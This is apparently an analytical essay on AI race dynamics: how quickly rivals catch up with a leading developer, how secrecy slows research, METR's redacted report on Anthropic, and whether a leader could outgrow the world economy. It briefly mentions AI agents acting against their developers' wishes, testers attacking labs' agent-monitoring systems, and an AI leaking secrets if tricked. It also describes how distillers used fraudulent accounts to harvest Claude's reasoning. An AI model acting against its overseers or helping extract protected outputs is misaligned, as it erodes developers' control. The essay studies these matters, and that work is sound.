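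Taxes don't remove Hanson's dilemma completely, because they come out of an economy that might grow faster with better AI. If a government spends 0.5% of national output on its programme each year and keeps the AI secret, economic growth of 3% a year would raise the programme's yearly budget by 16% in five years. If letting domestic companies use the AI raised growth to 10%, the budget would rise by 61%. The difference is small over one or two years, so a state that expected a short race could ignore it. In a longer race, it would do better to sell AI to its own industry, even if it kept the methods secret and sold nothing abroad.

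## How quickly secret improvements reach rivals

A project that sells access to its AI earns money to grow, but also lets rivals study the AI. How much it loses by selling access depends on how long its secrets would have lasted anyway. Isolation prevents only some of the ways rivals can learn those secrets. They can train on a model's answers, work out a method from what a company announces, hire people who know it, steal it, or discover it for themselves.

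### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the best public measure of how fast rivals catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a commercial model scored at least as well as each open-weight model to the day that model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

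| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model but was 93 days behind.

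Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster than closed ones and would catch up in about a year at those rates. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

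The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. Yet on the four benchmarks that SemiAnalysis used, it was the first open model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had by then been selling for more than a year.

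All these figures start from the day the leader began selling, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, matched the level Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. But Anthropic had been using the first version of Mythos, which has similar abilities, since 24 February. From that date, Ergo was about 280 days behind, so a few months of private use made Anthropic's lead 60% longer.

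### Learning from a model's answers

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, collecting its answers to train their own models. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000.

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. It also asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to train its own model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

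When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Selling a model therefore exposes it to distillers almost at once, though they still need time to collect its answers and train on them.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee in February 2026, according to Just Security. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic competes with them and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in the claim that they depend on American models. Interconnects offers another explanation, which is that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments (practice tasks for AI systems) and followers later buy the same environments at a steep discount. Defences against distillation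 don't prevent this. An isolated project could avoid the problem only by making its own environments or paying its suppliers not to resell them.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. The methods mainly protect transcripts of Claude's reasoning before it answers, which are more useful for training a rival's model than the answers alone. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage filter for attempts to extract it, and penalties that include charging for blocked queries. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

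Even a 99% cut may leave a distiller with something useful. It would reduce a campaign the size of MiniMax's to about 130,000 exchanges, nearly as many as DeepSeek had collected. The comparison is rough, because The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the cut in reasoning tokens, and we don't know how many reasoning tokens each exchange contained.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated in November that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six. If so, distillation had been shortening the American lead by at most three to six months, and probably less, since the estimate also reflects tighter controls on renting chips. It is too early to check the estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out three weeks after Anthropic described its defences, had the shortest lag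 in Raschka's table, but Moonshot had presumably done much of the training before those defences took effect.

Rivals can't train on a model's answers if they can't get them, so isolation completely prevents this kind of copying. If a project sells only its second-best model, rivals can train on that model's answers but not on those of its best model.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

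Parker Whitfill, who studied compute bottlenecks with Wu, has asked how OpenAI could legally or technically prevent a follower from using its models to take the lead. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a follower could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9. The follower would take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

Whether the follower takes the lead depends on what it gets from GPT-8. A customer can use the model to do research, but doesn't receive its weights or the methods that produced it. Suppose each new model takes the same amount of research, and each does research twice as fast as the last. A new model takes 12 months to develop with GPT-6's help, six with GPT-7's, and three with GPT-8's. Suppose also that the follower has as much compute as OpenAI, and has a model as good as GPT-6 on the day OpenAI finishes GPT-8.

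| What OpenAI sells from then on | Time the follower needs to match GPT-8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months |
| Always its second-best model | 5.6 months |
| Always its newest model | 4.5 months |

In this example the follower catches up much faster, but it still has to work through the missing steps while OpenAI uses the same or better models to move on. It can overtake OpenAI only if GPT-8 can show it a way to skip those steps. The example also weakens the case for selling the second-best model, because when a new model arrives every few weeks or months, the previous one helps a follower nearly as much as the newest.

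Companies can try to keep rivals out through their terms of sale. In 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was negotiating to buy it. But these terms are a weak defence against buyers who hide their identity, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggest. They are also the main legal basis for a complaint. Developers accuse distillers of breaking the terms of service rather than infringing copyright, because the law on AI models is uncertain, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* explains.

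Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to copy but no less useful for doing research. Intology's Locus system could use Opus 5 to improve a Chinese model because Opus 5 can write code and run experiments regardless of who owns the results. Limiting how much any outsider can use a model might help more, since a rival trying to catch up would want thousands of AI researchers at once.

Whitfill's argument fails entirely if a project keeps its newest model in-house, unless someone steals the weights. In that case the argument is stronger than in the original example, because the thief gets GPT-8 itself and can continue training it without having to work out any missing steps.

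### What an announcement gives away

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its full reasoning hidden. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way and showed users every step, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts. If DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI claims, those four months don't show how quickly a rival can work from an announcement alone. But news that a method works is valuable by itself. If a rival has ten equally promising ideas and needs six months to test each, it will take 33 months on average to find the one that works. An announcement that points to the right idea cuts this to six months.

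American officials had the same argument about the atomic bomb. In August 1945, five days after the attack on Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, thought the valuable secrets were the most technical ones, which the report left out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin's view that Groves's critics were closer to the truth, because even a general outline saved time. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new staff.

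Rivals may notice when an isolated project goes silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that work on nuclear fission had vanished from American and British journals, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. If an AI company suddenly stopped releasing models but kept buying chips, its rivals would likewise learn that it had probably found something, but not what it was, so isolation still keeps most information from reaching rivals this way.

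### People who take the knowledge with them

Isolation does little to stop staff from leaving. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, which generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor. A departing researcher can't memorise a model's weights, but will remember which experiments succeeded and which failed. They can also pass on unwritten skills, including a sense of which problems are worth working on.

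To keep its industrial techniques from rivals, Britain banned skilled workers in the eighteenth century from emigrating to practise their trade abroad, and from 1774 it also banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had spent years learning to run a cotton mill in Derbyshire, sailed to New York without plans or machines. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, rebuilt largely from memory.

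Kokotajlo counts the British bans as a failure, but Slater's mill started 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine it copied. That delay is more than two thirds of the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo thought would be decisive.

An AI company is unlikely to guard its secrets as well as Britain guarded its textile machinery. Slater had to cross an ocean in secret and then find backers and craftsmen, whereas a researcher who leaves OpenAI can start at a competitor nearby, with thousands of chips ready to use. But local craftsmen could build Slater's machines from wood and iron, while an AI method is of limited use to a rival without enough chips. The exporters of advanced chips are few and much easier to watch than the ships leaving eighteenth-century Liverpool.

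Britain also faced something like Hanson's dilemma over its ban, because its machine makers wanted foreign customers. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and dropped the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

### Stealing a design and stealing a model

Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the American design for a plutonium bomb, which it copied for its first test in 1949. In all, spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* nevertheless concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies, and that spying probably saved it only a little time.

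The delay was still four years, even with the design in hand, because most of the work was producing the material for the bomb. By analogy, a rival that steals a training method still has to get the chips and train a model. The same analysis suggests that spying will matter more if AI progress comes from a few simple ideas that are easy to pass on than if it comes mainly from making models larger.

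A stolen idea can also help a rival get around a restriction on materials. The United States and its allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The stolen design used plutonium, which Soviet reactors could make from poorer ore. Anthropic thinks distillation similarly helps Chinese companies get around limits on their chips.

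The comparison with the bomb fails if a thief takes a model's weights, because the weights are the finished product, not a design for building one, and the thief can copy them any number of times. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running them takes at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Mozilla recommends 64 or more, but a rival with a data centre could start work within days.

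Weights can spread quickly once they leak. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Isolation would have prevented that leak. An isolated project also needs fewer copies of its weights than a company that sells a popular model, which may run it in many data centres, some owned by its partners. But the project's staff could still leak the weights or hackers could still steal them, and foreign governments may take its secrecy as a sign that it has something worth stealing.

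Some spies volunteer. Ted Hall was 19 and working on the Manhattan Project when he offered his help to the Soviet Union, because he didn't want one country to have a monopoly on the bomb. An AI researcher who thinks no single company should control technology this powerful might reason the same way, and would have more reason to worry if the project were isolated.

### When rivals find it themselves

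Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI published its own proof a few hours later. Both companies proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

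Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, remarks that the techniques look similar. Each proof shortens the supposed calculation and then uses diagonalisation, an old method of building something that differs from every item on a list. But the results are not identical. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic showed that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(c·(log n)^(4/3))

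for some positive constant c, while OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. If OpenAI had simply copied Anthropic's proof that afternoon, it would probably have got the stronger result too. More likely, both companies already had a proof or were close to one. The few hours between them don't show how far apart the discoveries were, because OpenAI may have been holding its proof and published when it saw Anthropic's.

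A similar coincidence in July involved outsiders. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that an MIT student and two University of California cryptographers had each given OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the same open problem in quantum cryptography, and that the papers were submitted three hours apart. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* adds that a doctoral student received a draft of one proof on the same afternoon that he heard about the other in a meeting. Here the shared model is an obvious part of the explanation, because when a company sells a strong model, anyone with the same question has a chance of getting the same answer.

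Rivals may duplicate one another's secrets less often than these cases suggest. Everyone in the field knew of the VP versus VNP problem, but a trick for training models more cheaply doesn't appear on any list of open questions. A discovery that one company makes alone and keeps secret also goes unnoticed by outsiders, unlike one that two teams make on the same day.

Isolation can't stop rivals from discovering a secret independently. It can only slow them down, by denying them the leader's models and published ideas. If AI speeds up rivals' research, they will tend to find the secret sooner, even if no one leaks it. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of finding a particular secret by itself, which gives it an even chance of finding it within about 13 months. If AI makes the rival's research ten times as fast, that falls to about six weeks.

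### Whether fewer people would mean fewer leaks

In 2019, Kokotajlo wasn't particularly confident that leaks would fall behind research, and noted that new AI tools could make spying easier or harder. He later argued that spies would have nobody to recruit once AI did all the research.

A simple calculation shows how having fewer staff could reduce the risk of a leak. If each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 1,000 people and 2% with 20. If hackers also have a 10% chance of getting in each year, however many people know the secret, cutting the number from 1,000 to 20 lowers the total risk from 67% to 12%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from hackers. A project with few staff could also be far more selective than the Manhattan Project, which needed scarce scientists in the middle of a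 war and couldn't turn many away.

The methods would not be harder to copy, however, just because fewer people knew them. AI researchers keep their work in code, experiment records and weights, which a thief can copy exactly. Soviet spies could photograph documents but could not steal a physicist's judgement about which problem to try next. When an AI has that judgement, it is in the weights, so anyone who steals them gets it too. The AI might also reveal secrets if an outsider tricks it or if it has goals of its own.

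Kokotajlo's argument also applies only once people are no longer involved in the research. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the company's staff still know a great deal about how it trains its models and can leave for a competitor. While people are still involved, a leader gets some of the speed that makes secrets valuable, but its staff can still leak them.

If AI self-improvement greatly sped up research, a stolen method that took a year to put to use would be badly out of date, as Kokotajlo argued, but stolen weights might not be. Even if research moved a hundred times as fast as it does today, weights that took a day to copy and start up would be behind by only about three months of progress at today's rate. Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly that lag in December 2026.

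## What secrecy costs the research itself

An isolated project has to do its research without outsiders, who find mistakes in one another's work and take ideas in directions the inventor never considered. This is true even if the project has a rich government behind it and doesn't need customers, or has security good enough to keep its methods secret for years. Money can't easily replace outsiders' help, because a project doesn't know which mistakes it has missed.

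In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before taking it over completely. By October, METR believed such a speedup was happening at Anthropic.

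Outsiders find practical faults too. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

Customers find faults mainly because there are so many customers. If a model makes a certain error once in a million requests, 20 staff each sending it 100 requests a day will wait 500 days on average to see the error. A million customers each sending ten requests a day will together see it ten times a day on average. An isolated project could have AI agents send millions of test requests, but the agents would have to think of the kind of request that causes the error.

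Many of these errors wouldn't matter to a project that uses its AI only for research. A model that gives poor advice on tenancy law may still find a better way to train its successor. The project would suffer more if it later wanted to use the AI for something it had never tried.

### Secrets inside the project

A project may also keep secrets from its own staff, so that one disloyal employee can't reveal everything. If ten of its groups each pick ten ideas at random from the same list of 100 and test them without telling one another, they run 100 tests but cover only about 65 ideas on average. About a third of their compute therefore goes to repeated tests.

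Sealed groups can also miss dangers. General Groves limited what each part of the Manhattan Project knew about the others, and few people at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge knew what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a visitor from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos found the staff handling uranium dissolved in water. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes an accidental chain reaction more likely. Los Alamos had to tell the plant's engineers part of the secret before the engineers could make the plant safe.

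Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations on work that others can see, which they can't do at a project that forbids them to publish. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's acceleration. Safe Superintelligence has managed to hire despite being very secretive, but it had a famous founder and only about 20 employees. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that precautions against spies could drive scientists away from conscientious projects, which may leave less careful projects ahead.

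### Secret patents in the Second World War

The US Patent Office ran something close to an experiment in secrecy during the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress let the office order inventors to keep their applications secret, and the office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one application in 25. The inventions included radar, codes and synthetic materials. Inventors who received an order couldn't get a patent or disclose the invention, and could soon face up to two years in prison if they disclosed it. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

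Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden ending to study the orders' effects. He combined wartime records with data on nearly 2.5 million patents from 1920 to 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents because most of them stayed secret after the war.

Later inventors built less on inventions that had stayed secret for longer. Secret patents from 1945 applications received 15% more citations than those from 1940 applications, which the office could have kept hidden for five years. This figure comes from an early version of the study, reported in *Fact of the Week* (2019) by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. Gross thinks a generation of follow-on inventions was never made, because nobody could improve on work they had never seen.

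The orders also changed what companies worked on. Firms that received many of them moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. Firms outside the war effort reacted most strongly, while large firms reacted less. A case study of Du Pont suggests that the chemical company had to wait to bring its secret inventions to market.

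But the secrecy worked. Gross found that new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until the war was over.

These results may be too encouraging for an AI project that wants to protect a lead. Outsiders learned little for years and later work fell by only about an eighth, but citations to a patent can arrive for decades, so a few missing years make a modest difference to the total. An AI method may be out of date within a year or two, so the same delay could cover nearly all the time in which it was useful.

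### The 18-month rule

The United States later made a change in the opposite direction. It used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent, which often took several years. Under a law that took effect in late 2000, it publishes most of them 18 months after the inventor files.

Gross cites research on this change by the economist Deepak Hegde and colleagues, who compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. European authorities were already publishing theirs after 18 months. Once the new law made American inventions public about two years earlier, the American patents received more citations, and received them sooner. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, perhaps because they could see what others had already invented and avoid repeating it.

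Gross reports that some legal scholars doubt that patents teach inventors much. They argue that most of the information is available elsewhere, and that inventors and their lawyers have reasons to avoid reading old patents and to reveal as little as possible in new ones. The wartime orders are better evidence on this point because they banned every kind of disclosure.

### How AI research differs

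A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention. An AI company that publishes a training method usually gets no such right, and competitors can use the method the next day. Companies lost this monopoly, among other things, under the wartime orders, but an AI company doesn't give one up by keeping a method secret.

Gross points out that a secrecy order could leave a firm with only internal uses for its invention. An isolated AI project accepts the same limit by choice, but internal use is worth much more to it because an AI model can help its developer build a better one, whereas a new synthetic fibre doesn't help Du Pont invent the next. A company also avoids most of the commercial loss if it sells access to its model and keeps only its methods secret.

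The two fields also move at very different speeds. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best commercial ones, so requiring AI companies to publish their methods after 18 months would do little for a close rival. It could still help university researchers and evaluators, who need to understand how developers build their models but don't need to be first.

AI papers often come with code that readers can run, which makes them more useful than a deliberately vague patent. But many readers can't afford to test the ideas on a large model. If most of the useful follow-on work requires tens of thousands of chips, a company loses less by hiding its methods from people who don't have that many chips.

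### When secrecy costs less

If writing papers, tidying code and answering questions takes up 5% of researchers' working hours, a project with 1,000 researchers gains the equivalent of 50 more by not publishing. The actual gain is a little smaller, because researchers often discover gaps in their work when they explain it to strangers.

Secrecy can also make research worth paying for. A company might spend $100 million on experiments to find a method that a competitor could copy from a paper for $5 million. Only the company would have to recover the cost of the experiments from its customers. If it had to publish everything, it might not run them. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), an earlier version of his study, Gross notes that inventors widely use secrecy to protect their returns. He later suggested that large firms, and firms that already relied on secrecy, might benefit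 from a secrecy order if it held back their competitors.

AI agents may be able to do some of what outside colleagues do. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's researchers used to skip some experiments because the code took too long to write, as one of them told METR, and that they now test far more ideas with AI's help. A secretive project can therefore pursue ideas it would once have left to the rest of the field.

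AI agents are less promising as critics. If ten independent reviewers each have an even chance of missing a mistake, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases. Ten copies of the same model may share a blind spot, in which case the other nine add nothing. A project could get a second opinion from a competitor's model, but asking for one would reveal its secrets. An open-weight model would be a better choice, because it was trained differently and can run on the project's own chips.

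### Could a small, secret effort succeed?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about secret intelligence explosions argues that AI workers would keep secrets better than people do, because they can't leave the building and a company can monitor everything they do and erase their memories. A few scientists might direct thousands of them. If the company divided its remaining staff into sealed groups, AI assistants could give someone access to a secret when a task required it, which would reduce repeated work. The essay treats a secret explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible, and takes a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case.

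A reader doubted that several projects, especially isolated ones, could get that far. The reader expected a lot of competition, with cheap models doing much of the work of expensive ones, and thought the largest developers would make any sudden gains. The reader also thought that the evidence so far counted against secrecy and that the scenario required a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

The author replied that progress could be gradual inside a company and look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its research becomes four times as fast, its staff will see steady weekly progress, while the public will see four times the usual improvement with each release. The author added that existing competition hadn't stopped people from investing heavily in AI. The reader answered that companies would be worth more, and would do even more research, if investors expected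 less competition later.

The author and the reader seem to have had different projects in mind. The author was thinking of a leading company that becomes secretive after gathering chips, staff and years of user feedback. The reader's objections apply better to a newcomer that works alone from the start. The author's own cost estimate supports the reader, because even the $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by August 2026 falls below its range. A secret effort might need very few people, but it would still be large in every other way.

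The evidence so far also does not settle whether secrecy benefits a project overall. The leading companies already hide most of their methods, and they have done well. But they also sell to millions of people, so we can learn little from their success about a project that hides everything.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Mowshowitz recounts that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages assessing how fast the company was improving its models. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

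Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

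Anthropic loses little from the redactions, since it can read all 100 pages and correct its own mistakes. A company can get much of the benefit of outside criticism this way without telling its rivals anything, but the criticism comes from very few people. METR's work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, whereas a published method can attract thousands of critics for years.

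The public still knows more than it would have without METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from the public version. Those who fear a race between AI companies may also benefit if the redactions slow down Anthropic's competitors.

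The public can't judge the evidence for itself. METR was so unsure of the pace that it thought a year of Anthropic's work could equal anything from about 16 months to three years of progress at the old rate. In its summary of the redactions, METR wrote that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. More readers would be especially useful for evidence like this, because one might see an explanation the others had missed.

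The arrangement also leaves METR dependent on the company it is assessing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, received before or during the work, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contributions.

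Anthropic doesn't always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR said none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. A competitor could learn less from that subject than from an account of what makes research faster. The better an outsider's question about self-improvement is, the more likely its answer is to help a rival.

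Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, for the reasons McCandlish had given. Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter of the same title, that a risk of helping competitors might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to use its legal powers to get one.

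A few confidential readers would add little to the risk of a leak if they were as careful as Anthropic's own staff. In the earlier example of a secret that 1,000 people know, a dozen more would raise the yearly chance of a leak only from 63.2% to 63.7%. The readers' computers may be a bigger problem. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but every organisation that holds a copy of the report is another target for hackers.

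## Whether a leader could outgrow the rest of the world

A project could keep its secrets and stay ahead for years while controlling only a tiny part of the world. To dominate, it would have to turn better AI into something others can't match, such as weapons, political influence or industry. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines whether industry could be enough, with the country that leads in AI, or even a single company, coming to produce more than everyone else combined. If so, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

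### Why a larger economy might pull away

Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't manufacture the workers to run them. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, it can build the workers too. Higher output then pays for more labour, which raises output again, so Davidson thinks growth could keep accelerating. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

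His equation for an economy that grows this way is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting output and t is time. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so an economy with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

Suppose one country produces 50% more than another and both grow by 3% a year, which puts the smaller country about 14 years behind. If both later speed up along the same path, the gap stays at 14 years but the ratio of their outputs grows, as it did for the accelerating projects in earlier examples. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the larger country produces 128 times as much.

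### Why the leader needs more than half

This example treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade freely share in one another's growth, so Davidson's argument applies to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, it would face a bloc about three times its size.

The table applies Davidson's equation to a country that cuts itself off from a united rest of the world. World output starts at 100 and k is 0.001, so an economy of size 60 grows by 6% a year at first.

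| Year | Share of a country that starts with 25% | Share of a country that starts with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 19% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 69% |
| 13 | 1% | 77% |

After sixteen and a half years, the second country has 98% of world output. A country that stops trading therefore needs more than half of world output at the start, or the rest of the world will outgrow it.

A country with less than half could try to bargain for a larger share instead, but Davidson doubts this would work. The country would shrink relative to the others if it refused to trade, so it couldn't credibly demand much more than an equal share of the gains from trade.

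The threshold of one half assumes that both sides have equally good technology. If the leader's AI lets it grow twice as fast as another economy of the same size, it needs only a little more than a third of world output to outgrow the rest, because a third growing at double speed keeps pace with the other two thirds. This advantage lasts only while the leader's AI stays better, so a leader that starts below half depends heavily on keeping its secrets.

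### Britain, America and China

Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Davidson uses this to argue that a technological leader can far outgrow the rest of the world. The ratio of US output to everyone else's is now about one to three. If that ratio rose eightfold, to eight to three, the US would produce nearly three quarters of world output. The same rise would take China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

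The comparison shows that technology can greatly change a country's share of world output, but it is weak evidence that any country could pass one half. Britain took 400 years and still reached only 8%. A small share is also much easier to multiply by eight, because a country that already produces a quarter of world output has far fewer customers left to win from competitors. And Britain's machines spread to other countries, as Samuel Slater's mill showed.

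A group of allies wouldn't need such a rise. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. Together they already produce more than half, at 50.5%, but their share would fall below half if Canada left.

Davidson also considers whether the allies would trust one another. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

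### The price of cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs, and the chip industry alone depends on firms in several countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its former level. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60% and be on course to outgrow the rest. It would recover in about 19 months if its output then doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. Davidson thinks a government might accept the temporary loss of output.

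The result changes if the damage is uneven. Suppose the leader's output falls from 60 to 20 because it loses its chip suppliers, while everyone else's falls only from 40 to 20. The leader has then given up its advantage. Davidson thinks a gradual withdrawal is more plausible than a sudden one, since the leader could replace its suppliers one at a time while its economy kept growing. It might also threaten to leave in order to get a trade deal that still let it pull ahead.

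### When technology spreads through trade

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument, and it is the point he is least certain about. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan did in the twentieth century and China did in Yudkowsky's example. Physical products are especially hard to keep secret, because anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

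He also expects AI companies to spread the technology themselves, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States and AI is worth much more when it can direct them. For example, an American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation and be subject to German taxes.

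The American company would have little reason to refuse the work. Suppose it earns $10 million from the German factory, and other foreign firms later gain $100 million by copying the robots. The sale makes the company richer but reduces America's share of the world economy. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many such sales even though each made Americans better off, and customers might turn to Chinese AI instead. The government would face Hanson's dilemma, with the added difficulty that the sellers don't share its aim.

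Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't think ordinary American politics would support such an effort against other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their limits on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it, using obedient AI to control the economy.

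### One company against $400 trillion

A company has a single management, so it can decide more easily than a country which sales to refuse, but it starts from a much smaller base. Davidson thinks a company would have to succeed at two things.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a company first needs a monopoly on the best AI. It might get ahead by automating its research before anyone else, then buy up most of the world's compute, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

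Second, the leader needs factories, machines and power stations. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson assumes the world's productive capital is worth four times as much, or $400 trillion. Even a company that could spend $1 trillion a year couldn't buy more than half of that capital, so it would have to build capital that can produce more capital.

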